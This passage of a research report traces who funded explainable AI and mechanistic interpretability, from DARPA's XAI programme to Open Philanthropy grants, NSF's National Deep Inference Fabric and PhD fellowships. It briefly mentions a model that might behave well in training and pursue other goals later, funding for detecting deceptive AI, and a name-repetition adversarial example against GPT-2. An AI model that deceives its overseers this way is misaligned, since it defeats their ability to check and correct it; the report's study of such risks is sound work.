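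DARPA's influence on Grad-CAM is harder to judge. The method produces a heat map from one of a network's later layers, which consists of many grids of numbers, each responding to some pattern in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much it raises the score for a label, adds the weighted grids together, and keeps only the positive values. Ramprasaath Selvaraju, Dhruv Batra, Devi Parikh and colleagues posted the method in October 2016, before proposals to DARPA were due on 1 November. A later version of the paper acknowledges the XAI programme's support for Batra and Parikh. The programme can't have paid for the original idea, because its contracts didn't start until May 2017. The prospect of a contract may have given the group a reason to hurry, but their long list of other sponsors suggests they would have done the work anyway.

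SHAP is at least as widely used as LIME today. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, at the University of Washington, based it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. In SHAP, the payoff is the model's prediction and the players are the inputs. They posted the paper in the month the XAI programme began and acknowledged support from science and health funders, so SHAP did not depend on the programme.

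The case that the programme started research on explanation algorithms is therefore weak, given the timing and the other funders. DARPA also chose teams that had already published work, which weakens the case further. But the programme did fund one line of algorithmic research during some of that research's most productive years.

That line of work came from MIT, whose researchers worked with the defence contractor Raytheon BBN and Georgia Tech on one of the 11 teams. In 2014 Bolei Zhou, Antonio Torralba and colleagues found units inside a scene classifier that responded to particular objects, such as lamps, although nobody had trained it to recognise objects. Network Dissection, by David Bau, Zhou and colleagues, introduced a way to measure how well units matched such concepts. They collected images in which people had outlined 1,197 visual concepts, from colours to whole objects, and checked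 how much the region where a unit was active overlapped with each outlined area. If the overlap was large enough, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept. When they replaced the units with random combinations of units, the number of detectors fell sharply. This contradicted the report by Szegedy and colleagues that single units were no more meaningful than random combinations.

With XAI money, the group went from labelling units to changing them. In GAN Dissection, Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures, found the units associated with trees and switched them off. The trees disappeared from the pictures, while the buildings behind them remained. In 2020 they applied the same test to a scene classifier. Removing the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts cut its accuracy on that category from 81 to 64 per cent, where guessing would give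 50. Unlike a heat map, these experiments show that the units contribute to the output. Bau later set up a group at Northeastern University that studies how language models work internally, part of what researchers now call mechanistic interpretability.

This line of research clearly lasted. DARPA didn't start it, and NSF and IBM also funded it, so the experiments might have happened anyway. DARPA's money most plausibly let the group do more of them, sooner, at a time when few researchers were intervening on units in this way.

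### What the user studies found

DARPA put unusual effort into testing whether explanations helped users. Gunning and Aha describe four experimental conditions. One group used a team's system with its explanations, another used it without them, and a third saw partial explanations. A control group used a conventional system with no explanations. Comparing the first two groups shows what the explanations contributed. Comparing the second with the control shows whether the changes that made a model explainable also made it less useful.

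The evaluator's measures included how satisfied people were with an explanation, how well they could predict the system's behaviour, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong. The last is demanding, since a confident explanation that makes people trust every answer would raise their satisfaction but do harm when the answer is wrong.

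Oregon State University's team tested 124 people on a simple strategy game played by an AI agent. Each person saw either saliency maps of what the agent was attending to, bars showing the rewards it predicted for each possible move, both, or neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. But the combined explanation was tiring to read, and in some situations the group that saw it was worse than the others at predicting the agent's next move.

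The team then borrowed the after-action review from the army, in which soldiers discuss what they expected to happen, what did happen and why. People who reviewed the AI's decisions this way found more flaws in its reasoning than people who didn't, and raised fewer false alarms. Structured questions may therefore have been as useful as a better visual explanation.

When the programme ended in 2021, its leaders reported that about 12,700 people had taken part in the user studies, around 10,800 of them unsupervised, often through online labour markets. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance mainly when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and were most useful when the AI was wrong. They could also overload people, as Oregon State had found. The leaders concluded that no single kind of explanation works for every user. On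 this evidence, DARPA learned when explanations help but didn't get the general-purpose explainable systems it had hoped for.

People can like an explanation without making better decisions, so the finding on preferences is little evidence of whether the programme met its main goal. Later studies conflict on whether explanations improve decisions. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) reports that popular general-purpose explanation methods didn't improve people's performance on the practical tasks that had motivated them. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports three studies of people using an AI system to help identify mushrooms, where trusting a wrong answer could mean eating something poisonous. Visual explanations could lead people to trust the system more appropriately and make more correct decisions. The two results are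 compatible if explanations help more when people can check them against something visible, such as a mushroom's gills.

DARPA made it hard to compare its XAI teams. It had planned to give them all common test problems in the second phase, but by 2019 the plan was for the developers and the evaluator to choose the problems together. The teams' first tests already ranged from Atari games to cooking videos and questions about photographs. The teams had no equivalent of TrojAI's leaderboard, and nobody could rank their many experiments. Explanations for different users and tasks may not fit on one scale, but the lack of shared tests also made it difficult to tell which of the 11 approaches deserved more money.

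Even so, the programme has a stronger claim to have changed research on testing explanations with people than research on algorithms. Experiments by Kulesza and Ribeiro came before it, and Burnett, who had worked on the 2015 interface, was on Oregon State's team. But Gunning told applicants that each development team should combine a machine-learning group with one from human-computer interaction. Many of the machine-learning researchers had probably never run an experiment on people, and few other sponsors would have made them do it. As AIhub notes, such studies take a lot of time, and a researcher could publish a new explanation method without one.

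*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviews 97 papers, published over about five years, in which researchers tested explanations on people. It groups their measures into trust, understanding, usability and joint human-AI performance, which is close to DARPA's 2016 list. The similarity is weak evidence of DARPA's influence, since anyone designing such a study might choose similar measures. The period it covers coincides with the programme, but also with the rapid growth of machine learning.

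DARPA also wanted the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into a computational model that could predict how well a given explanation would work, but this part of the human research faded. The model would have let designers screen explanations by computer before testing them on people. It was due after two years, and in February 2018 DARPA still planned to deliver it during fiscal year 2019. In the schedule that Gunning and Aha published in the summer of 2019, it had become a "theoretical model". By then IHMC had drawn a diagram of how an explanation leads to understanding, trust and use, and developed ways to measure each stage. Other researchers adopted its questionnaires, but no predictive model seems to have come into general use, and user studies remain the normal way to test an explanation. IHMC probably found too little in existing psychology to calculate from. Although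 the model didn't work, it had no obvious second sponsor, so it was among the DARPA-funded projects least likely to have been funded otherwise.

### Where the name came from

The term "explainable AI" is older than DARPA's programme. Michael van Lent and colleagues used it in a 2004 paper to describe a feature of an army training game that let students ask a computer-controlled soldier why he had acted as he did. DARPA cites the paper in its call for proposals.

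Few people used the term "explainable AI" before 2016, and researchers on neural networks were more likely to write about "interpretable" or "transparent" models. Gunning and Aha say that DARPA preferred "explainable" because the programme was about explanations that people could understand, and because the word pointed to psychological research on how people explain things. After DARPA's call, "XAI" became a common label for workshops, surveys and research groups, including many that DARPA never funded.

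The tests for grants only partly apply to a name, which researchers can adopt without funding. The timing is consistent with DARPA having spread the term XAI, because wide use followed the announcement and no rival sponsor was promoting the same label. It is much less clear whether the name changed what people studied. A group that had worked on interpretable models in 2015 could call the same work XAI in 2018, and publication counts on explainability appear to have been rising before DARPA paid the first team.

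European law also makes DARPA's influence harder to isolate. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and many people read it as giving individuals a right to an explanation of automated decisions, although lawyers disagree about whether it does. Afroogh and colleagues say this made explainability a matter of legal compliance for companies. A bank that needed to explain why its software had refused a loan had a reason to pay for research whether or not DARPA existed. The agency most likely gave an expanding field its usual name and helped researchers from separate disciplines find each other's work. If so, it affected the field's organisation more than its existence.

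### Explanations that don't match the model

Critics argue that much of what is called explainable AI doesn't explain anything. Afroogh and colleagues concentrate on post-hoc explanations, which a second method produces after a model has been trained. LIME, for example, uses a simple formula that only imitates the classifier. The critics argue that if the second model matched the first exactly, the first would no longer be a black box and people could study it directly. If it doesn't match, either the explanation is unfaithful to what the first model computes or nobody knows how faithful it is. A user may therefore trust a system because of an explanation that doesn't describe how it works.

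Experiments had already given them some support. In 2018 Julius Adebayo, Been Kim and colleagues replaced the internal numbers of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer. This destroys what a network has learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change completely. For some popular methods, the highlighted pictures stayed almost the same, mostly tracing edges in the image. Basic saliency maps and Grad-CAM did change, so they passed the test, though passing doesn't prove that an explanation is right.

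Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study by Robert Hoffman, a psychologist who had led IHMC's work for the programme. DARPA had paid him to work out what a good explanation is. He examined 34 explanation systems published from 2019 to 2021 and found that most gave shallow explanations. The kind that helped users most, which lets them interact with the system and see it adapt, was also the rarest. His study is one of the strongest pieces of evidence against the field that DARPA promoted.

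They hold DARPA partly responsible because they think its programme brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream and made inherently interpretable models an afterthought. The programme's documents don't fully support this. Its call for proposals included interpretable models as one of three approaches and cited rule lists by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues as an example. Rudin later became the best-known advocate of using such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. At least two of the 11 teams, at UCLA and the University of Texas at Dallas, worked largely on models with an explicit structure. Outside the programme, however, researchers mostly adopted tools like LIME and SHAP, which they could apply to an existing model in a few lines of code. DARPA's choice of projects can't explain that, although its publicity may have contributed.

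An explanation can be incomplete without being false, and this is the best reply to the dilemma. Suppose a researcher covers the metal letter on the X-ray and the diagnosis changes from pneumonia to healthy. She has learned something true about the network without needing a copy of the entire model, and she can repeat the test on a thousand other images. Similarly, LIME's explanations gave the students only a crude picture of the wolf classifier, but it was enough for most of them to see that they shouldn't trust it. The experiments on switching off units go further, because they test a proposed explanation by changing the model itself.

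Afroogh and colleagues accept part of this. They say that explanation tools are useful for tasks such as debugging, and they criticise explanations meant to win users' trust. The reply is convincing for a developer, who can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and run more tests. It is less convincing for the analyst in DARPA's first challenge problem, who has a queue of alerts and no time to experiment on the software. She largely has to accept the explanation as given, and the user studies provide only mixed evidence that this will improve her decisions.

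DARPA's 2016 web page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* promised a library of tools for building future explainable systems. Kitware, a software company on Berkeley's team, assembled an open-source toolkit from the teams' work. The Pentagon's digital and AI office has since supported the part that makes saliency maps, for engineers who test image-recognition systems before deployment.

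## Who paid for mechanistic interpretability?

Researchers at companies did much of the founding work on mechanistic interpretability. In November 2017, six months after DARPA's explainable AI teams started, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert at Google published "Feature Visualization", which describes a method for seeing what a single unit in an image classifier responds to. The method starts with an image of random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time to make the unit respond as strongly as possible. If the finished picture is full of dogs' snouts, the unit probably detects snouts.

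Outside Google, researchers at the University of Montreal had tried feature visualization on smaller networks in 2009, and the MIT group behind Network Dissection had published its method for labelling units in April 2017. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat Network Dissection and feature visualization as early work on the same problem. Both methods show what a part of a network does across many inputs, while LIME and similar tools explain one decision.

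Olah then moved to OpenAI, where he and his colleagues studied the connections between units in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google had built in 2014. One of its units detects wheels, and a unit in the next layer detects cars. The connection between them is positive only at the bottom of the car detector's field of view, because cars have wheels at the bottom. The researchers called a group of units connected in this way a circuit, and began publishing their results in March 2020. They understood one circuit, which detects curves, well enough to build a working replacement by setting the connection strengths by hand.

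In 2021 Olah helped found Anthropic, where researchers looked for circuits in language models. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its many attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. In December 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again, an induction head finds what followed the earlier "Marie" and raises the score for "Curie".

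All three companies paid for this work through salaries and computing, so no public record shows what it cost.

### The 2021 request for proposals

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the call, offered up to $1 million over two years for projects in four areas, including interpretability. Anyone could apply, including people with no university or company affiliation. Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months, which was stricter than the foundation's usual requirement.

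Olah wrote the interpretability part, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published as *Interpretability*. He argued that testing catches the failures a developer expects but may miss unexpected ones. A model might deliberately behave well during training and pursue other goals later. Programmers deal with unexpected faults in ordinary software partly by reading the code. If researchers could turn a network's parameters back into readable algorithms, auditors could check networks similarly.

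He estimated that researchers had worked out about 30 per cent of InceptionV1's neurons, more than for any other network. The largest circuit anyone had explained had about 50,000 parameters, while the language models of the time had billions. He therefore preferred rigorous explanations of small parts of a model to loose explanations of a whole one, and wanted methods that could plausibly scale up.

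Olah also described an obstacle that later became a research topic. If an auditor finds that a unit for "female" excites a unit for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor", that is good evidence of bias. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If the "female" unit also responds to wheels and trees, and the "nurse" unit also responds to cars and waterfalls, the auditor can't tell what the connection between them means. Olah asked whether researchers could "unfold" such a network into one whose units each have a single meaning.

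So a company's co-founder had written the brief for a foundation's grants, and he asked mainly for more work like his own. By the definitions used here, the call can't have opened mechanistic interpretability as a whole. It could still have opened a branch outside the companies, if the foundation paid people to start before anyone else would.

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* reports a total of $14,459,002 in funding in April 2022 for projects by at least 24 people. The six in interpretability were David Bau at Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Roger Grosse at Toronto, and Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, who were listed without an institution. The foundation published only the overall total, but if all 24 had received the same amount, interpretability's share would have been about $3.6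 million.

Bau and Fong had both published on interpretability by 2017, so their grants added to existing research programmes. The two people without an institution are more likely to have needed the money, since few government schemes would have considered them. Open Philanthropy later raised the total to $15,700,072, added Surya Ganguli at Stanford and removed those two people's names from the record, so the award now appears to have funded only established organisations.

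### Locating a fact in GPT

One question in Olah's brief was how language models store factual knowledge. *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022) proposed an answer in February 2022, after the application deadline but two months before the awards.

Researchers gave GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model, unfinished sentences such as "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", which it completes with "soccer". They then scrambled the numbers that represent the name, so that the model got the sport wrong. With the name still scrambled, they restored the original internal values, one position and one layer at a time. If restoring a single value brought back the right answer, that value was probably carrying the fact. Across 1,000 facts, the values with a strong effect included some in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process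 each token separately, were mainly responsible.

To check this explanation, the team tried to rewrite individual facts. They treated one MLP's weight matrix *W* as a lookup table in which a name is the key *k* and what the model knows about it is the value. To store a new value, they changed the matrix to

*W* + *v*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ.

They calculated *v* so that the new matrix returns the new value when it receives *k*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other entries small. After they used this method to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in a larger model, the model described taking a train from Berlin to Rome to reach the tower.

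In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave a higher probability to the new fact than to the old one 99.9 per cent of the time, and 89 per cent of the time when the question was reworded. For similar subjects, such as other Paris landmarks, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 74 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before any edit. Retraining part of the model on the new fact did equally well on the first two measures but reduced the third to 40 per cent. This is good evidence that the method can edit a fact precisely, but the evidence that the fact is stored in a single layer seems weaker. Sharkey and colleagues cite later work by Meng's group among results suggesting that whole layers are too coarse a unit for understanding a network.

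Meng had support from two DARPA programmes, XAI and SAIL-ON, which was about AI systems facing unfamiliar situations. The contract numbers date from fiscal years 2018 and 2020. Yonatan Belinkov, at the Technion, had support from the Israel Science Foundation, the Azrieli Foundation and a university fellowship. Open Philanthropy isn't in the acknowledgements of the February version. An academic team therefore answered one of Open Philanthropy's questions, mostly with government money, before Open Philanthropy had paid anyone to work on it.

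### A circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues applied the circuits approach to GPT-2 small, a real language model. They explained how it completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

They used path patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two sentences, replaces a signal between two components in one run with the same signal from the other run, and measures how the answer changes. Working backwards from the output, they found 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together perform the task. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others pass on the position of the first "John", which keeps a final group of heads from attending to it. That group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

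The team measured success by the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. With every head outside the circuit disabled, this difference was within 13 per cent of the full model's. But when they disabled the heads that copy the name, the difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They also searched for combinations of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst combination produced a gap between the two of 87 per cent of the original score difference, which showed that the explanation was incomplete.

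The account of the circuit was still good enough to predict a weakness. If the model works by selecting the name that appears only once, mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. When the team added a sentence about Mary, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent before. A control sentence about John did not have this effect. The team acknowledged that someone could have found this attack without knowing the circuit, but it is a rare case of interpretability research producing an adversarial example.

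The acknowledgements thank eleven people for feedback and name no funder, so a search of acknowledgements would count the paper as unfunded. The five authors worked at Redwood Research, the nonprofit that had trained the violence classifier described earlier, and at UC Berkeley. Open Philanthropy was supporting Redwood, and its earlier grant for Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley ran until December 2022. It also funded a Kevin Wang in April 2022. If he is the lead author, the foundation supported the paper by three routes, but the grant page gives no affiliation that would confirm this.

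This paper probably depended on philanthropy more than any other academic or independent paper examined here. Redwood had no product to sell, and no government grant for the project is on record. Steinhardt had previously worked on certified defences, so the foundation's money also seems to have helped a robustness researcher enter a second field. It is uncertain how long the result would have taken without that money. In July 2023, eight months after this paper, researchers at Google DeepMind published a circuit analysis of a 70-billion-parameter model, but they used techniques from the GPT-2 paper, so their date isn't a fair estimate of when a company would have reached the result alone. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the sentence task with the same small model, because the answer is a single token and earlier findings are available for comparison.

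### Automating the search

Finding a circuit by hand took months. Arthur Conmy, Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated one step of the process in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their program represents the model as a diagram, with lines connecting components that send signals to each other. Working back from the output, it takes each line in turn and replaces its signal with the one it carries when the model processes a different sentence. If the model's predictions hardly change, the program deletes the line. The remaining lines form the proposed circuit.

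When they tried this on a circuit for comparing numbers that others had found by hand, the program kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 lines, all of them in the earlier circuit. The method tended to miss components that work against the right answer, and its results depended heavily on how large a change counted as "hardly". The team also acknowledged that circuits found by hand may themselves be wrong, which weakens the comparison. Later researchers have tried to cut the effort further. *MechRL* (2026) describes a program that learns from twelve behaviours how to find circuits, then finds them for new behaviours without another search.

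Conmy was independent, and his colleagues worked at University College London, Cambridge and the nonprofit FAR AI. They say the project depended on Redwood's REMIX programme, which brought in early-career researchers to work on interpretability. FAR AI supplied computing, as did Hofvarpnir Studios, a nonprofit that runs machines for safety researchers, and Conjecture, an AI company in London. Open Philanthropy has funded Redwood, Hofvarpnir and FAR AI, but the acknowledgements don't mention it, so a reader could easily miss that one foundation had funded the organisations behind much of the support.

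### Splitting units into features

Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and colleagues worked on Olah's problem of units with several meanings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), they started from the theory that a network has more concepts to represent than it has units, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover the patterns. It converts the model's internal values *h* into a list of features *z*, usually longer than *h*, and rebuilds *h* from the list. If *ĥ* is the rebuilt version, training minimises

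‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α × the sum of |*z*ᵢ|.

The squared difference keeps the copy accurate. The sum pushes most features to zero, so only a few explain any one piece of text. The number α sets the balance between the two. The design is still in use, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes it in nearly the same form.

In a model with 70 million parameters, one feature responded almost only to apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s", the letter that follows an apostrophe in words like "let's". The recovered features were also easier to describe than individual units, based on a test in which one language model described a feature and another used the description to predict when the feature would be active. But the features didn't capture everything. When the team replaced the values in one layer with the autoencoder's copy, the model's perplexity,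 a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, rose from 25 to 40.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" was cheap to produce. Training an autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so the main cost was people's time. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes mostly small grants, supported co-author Logan Riggs, and Open Philanthropy supported Robert Huben. Hoagy Cunningham had help from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, with money from the charity AI Safety Support. CoreWeave provided computing through EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and OpenAI gave credits for using its models.

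| Paper | Funding acknowledged | Computing or model access acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, February 2022 | DARPA, Israel Science Foundation, Azrieli Foundation, Technion fellowship | None |
| *Interpretability in the Wild*, November 2022 | None | None |
| *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, April 2023 | Redwood Research | Hofvarpnir Studios, FAR AI, Conjecture |
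| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, September 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, AI Safety Support (through MATS) | CoreWeave, OpenAI |

Only the first row lists government money, and its paper is also the only one led from a university laboratory with a long record in interpretability. The other three papers depended on nonprofits that employed people or paid them individually. NSF and DARPA rarely support researchers this way, so it is hard to see which agency would have paid Riggs or Huben.

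The sparse autoencoder paper is also a case where it is unusually clear what would have happened without the grants. In October 2023, about three weeks after it came out, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the same technique worked on their own small language model. Even if the independent team could have done nothing without its funders, the grants sped up the basic finding by at most about three weeks. They may have done more to spread it, because the independent team used a public model that anyone could study. By May 2024, Anthropic had used the technique to extract up to 34 million features from one of its commercial models, which no one on a small grant could have afforded.

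### University laboratories and the National Deep Inference Fabric

That difference in scale became a problem for universities. Companies let customers send text to their best models and read the replies, but not inspect the models' internal values. Outside researchers can download some large models, but need many expensive processors to run them. A doctoral student could study GPT-2 small on one machine but had no good way to check whether the results held for a model a thousand times larger.

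In May 2024 NSF announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform that would give US researchers access to the internal computations of large language models. NSF described this as something academia lacked. Bau leads the project (Northeastern University, 2024). The platform keeps large models running on central machines. A researcher sends a short program that specifies which internal values to read or change, and the platform runs it and returns the results. To run the experiment by Meng and colleagues, for instance, a researcher would only need to specify which values to scramble and restore.

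The computing runs on a cluster at the University of Illinois that NSF also supports, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. The $9 million therefore understates the government's contribution. However, NSF doesn't commit the full $9 million at the start. HigherGov, which compiles federal award data, shows commitments rising from $1,609,400 to $6,191,643. By 2026 the platform was open, and NDIF was advertising free remote access.

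Open Philanthropy was funding Bau's laboratory as well. Its grants were smaller, and most of them came earlier.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Not published separately | Interpretability project under the 2021 call |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $562,128 over two years | Interpreting large language models |
| May 2024 | NSF | $9 million | National Deep Inference Fabric |
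| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1,095,017 over two years | Interpreting large language models |
| After November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $116,072 | Postdoctoral post for Sam Marks |

The three foundation grants with published amounts total $1.77 million, about a fifth of NSF's award. Open Philanthropy's first grant and its 2024 renewal supported Bau's own research, and the grant for Marks funded one person's work on mechanistic interpretability in Bau's laboratory. NSF paid for a facility that outside groups can use, including those that have never had an interpretability grant. A company would have had little reason to offer such a facility to its competitors, and a foundation used to backing particular researchers might have hesitated to run a national service. Judged by its purpose, the NSF award is probably highly additional, although companies already had the same ability in-house.

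Open Philanthropy gave $1 million over two years for research led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard. They planned to study whether language models form internal representations of their users and of themselves. Both were well known for interpretability research, much of it done at Google. In 2022, Meng and colleagues had thanked Wattenberg for financial support and other help.

### Who came first

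Which funder came first depends on how mechanistic interpretability is defined. If it includes research on the roles of units inside a network, the government came first. NSF and the Defense Department were supporting Bau's former group at MIT by April 2017, five years before the first awards from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, and DARPA's XAI programme later joined them. The government had therefore supported Bau for years before Open Philanthropy found him.

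The order is the same for language models, though the gap is smaller. Belinkov and colleagues were tracing gender bias to particular components of a language model in 2020, and Meng had DARPA support before the foundation chose anyone to fund.

Anthropic was the first to fund work on finding circuits in language models, in December 2021. Outside the companies, philanthropy was probably first. Redwood's paper came 18 months before NSF announced the Fabric, and the April 2022 awards came 25 months before it. The Fabric is NSF's largest dedicated award, and a smaller one from before 2024 could shorten these gaps. General NSF funding may also have supported students working on the topic under awards that don't mention it.

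The records suggest that philanthropy paid for a set of nonprofits and independent researchers who worked on language models when government programmes had no obvious place for them. It also gave some university groups money to concentrate on language models about two years before NSF's large award. But it is too strong to say that philanthropy created the academic branch of mechanistic interpretability. Bau's laboratory is perhaps the best-known part of that branch, and its methods grew out of research at MIT that government agencies and companies had funded.

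The review by Sharkey and colleagues gives some idea of how large the nonprofit part of the field had become by 2025. Of its 29 authors, about 13 worked at nonprofits and small research institutes, nine at universities and seven at companies. This isn't a fair sample, since Apollo Research, which employed six of the 29, organised the review for the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. Even so, in most areas of machine learning it would be unusual for a review of open problems to have more authors from nonprofits than from universities.

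### Would companies have done it anyway?

Sceptics of AI safety philanthropy argue that companies would have done much the same interpretability research without donors' money. In their view, companies already had enough reason to do it, because customers don't like to rely on a black box and engineers can fix a model more easily if they know what went wrong inside it.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen were about mechanistic interpretability, more than any other area except human feedback, and ten were about robustness. The researchers also judged that companies would neglect three areas unless governments, universities or philanthropists stepped in. These included the safety of many AI systems interacting, but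 not interpretability.

These figures support the sceptics on the period after 2022, but the study covers only published papers and assigns each to a single topic. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability is easier to publish than some other safety research because it helps attackers less. It may therefore make up less than 24 per cent of all safety work inside companies. A count of papers also can't show how much of the research would have happened if nobody outside the companies had been working on the same questions.

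The companies' motives are harder to separate from philanthropy than the argument implies. Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale AI risks was an important reason for founding all three, but they left such values out of their analysis of incentives. If Anthropic has a large interpretability team because its founders are worried about AI, customers' dislike of black boxes doesn't explain the team. Meta and Microsoft, which have similar customers and a different history, would make a useful comparison, but the study didn't include them.

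Philanthropic funders also supplied some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years for general support, and the circuits research started within that period. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. His investment wasn't a grant, and neither payment was for interpretability. By the time the first circuits article appeared, OpenAI had a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, so the foundation probably deserves only a small share of the credit. Still, neither company is a clean example of what happens without philanthropy.

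People also moved from the philanthropic side to the companies. Catherine Olsson, who had investigated many of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, went to Anthropic and co-wrote its 2022 paper on induction heads. By 2025 Conmy was at Google DeepMind. Cunningham and MacDiarmid joined Anthropic, as did Marks after his postdoctoral post. A defender of the grants can say that they trained people whose later papers count as company research. A sceptic can reply that companies with billions of dollars could have trained their own staff, and that donors ended up paying for their recruitment. Both may be right, but someone who enters the field two years earlier on a small grant still produces two more years of research, whoever pays their salary afterwards.

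The sceptics have the better case on the early company research. Feature visualization and the first circuits research came before the 2021 call, and Anthropic described induction heads before the foundation had made any awards under it. The interpretability part of the call was largely a company researcher asking outsiders to join in. On sparse autoencoders, the dates show that Anthropic would have reached the same results almost immediately. Their case is weaker for the GPT-2 circuit, since no company is known to have been close to publishing it, and weaker still for research that needs independence from the companies. Redwood could publish a detailed account of where its own explanation failed without worrying about what customers would think. Anthropic has also often reported the limits of its methods, but when a company does this, outsiders have to trust its choice of what to report.

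Delaney and colleagues argue that universities may be particularly good at mechanistic interpretability because much of it doesn't need the largest models and leads naturally to papers. This is a reason to fund academic work even if companies aren't neglecting the subject. The argument was stronger when GPT-2 small was an acceptable model to test on. As interest shifts to behaviour that appears only in more capable models, researchers outside the companies will depend more on shared facilities such as Bau's.

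Schmidt Sciences is now funding work on one such question, how to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project, for one to three years, to develop new ways of doing this. Olah had included deliberate deception among his questions in 2021 and noted that researchers would first have to define it. Companies also have reasons to want a test for deception, but they have an interest in how their own models score on it.

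## Did PhD fellowships bring new people into these fields?

Doctoral students are still choosing a research subject, whereas professors usually already have one, so a funder has a better chance of changing what people work on if it pays students directly. Open Philanthropy did this through the Open Phil AI Fellowship, for which it selected students from 2018 to 2022.

Each year through the fifth year of the doctorate, fellows received a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*. Doctoral students in any year and any country could apply, as could undergraduates about to start a doctorate. Applicants sent a CV, up to three letters of recommendation and a two-page statement on how their research interests related to catastrophic risks from advanced AI. By the last round, two staff members, Nick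 Beckstead and Asya Bergal, read the statements along with a few outside machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy told applicants that Beckstead and Bergal knew the field broadly but weren't experts in any part of it.

The statement didn't commit applicants to a topic. They could succeed by proposing research the foundation considered valuable, or by reasoning carefully about the risks. Fellows could later change subject within AI, take the money to another university or do internships anywhere. Open Philanthropy did suggest topics, in three broad groups: getting AI systems to learn what people want, making them reliable on unusual or hostile inputs, and interpretability. This report covers the last two.

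| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost | Fellows whose profile mentions interpretability or robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | Over 180 | $1,245,000 | 2 |
| 2019 | 8 | Over 175 | $2,325,000 | 4 |
| 2020 | 10 | Over 380 | $2,300,000 | 3 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,000,000 | 2 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not published | $1,840,000 | 8 |
| **Total** | **41** | | **$8,710,000** | **19** |

The last column is a generous count because it includes people who listed one of the two fields among several interests. About 11 of the 19 people counted focused mainly on one of these fields.

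Open Philanthropy's announcement of the 2018 class, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, gives a cost of $1,245,000, while Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $1,135,000 for the same seven people. Both totals are estimates that depend on future tuition fees and exchange rates. Sempere (2022) took the lower figure from Open Philanthropy's database for *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, so Open Philanthropy probably raised its estimate later and Good Ventures kept the old one. For 2021, Open Philanthropy announced four fellows but published profiles of five. The fifth may have joined after staff wrote the announcement.

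### What six fellows had already published

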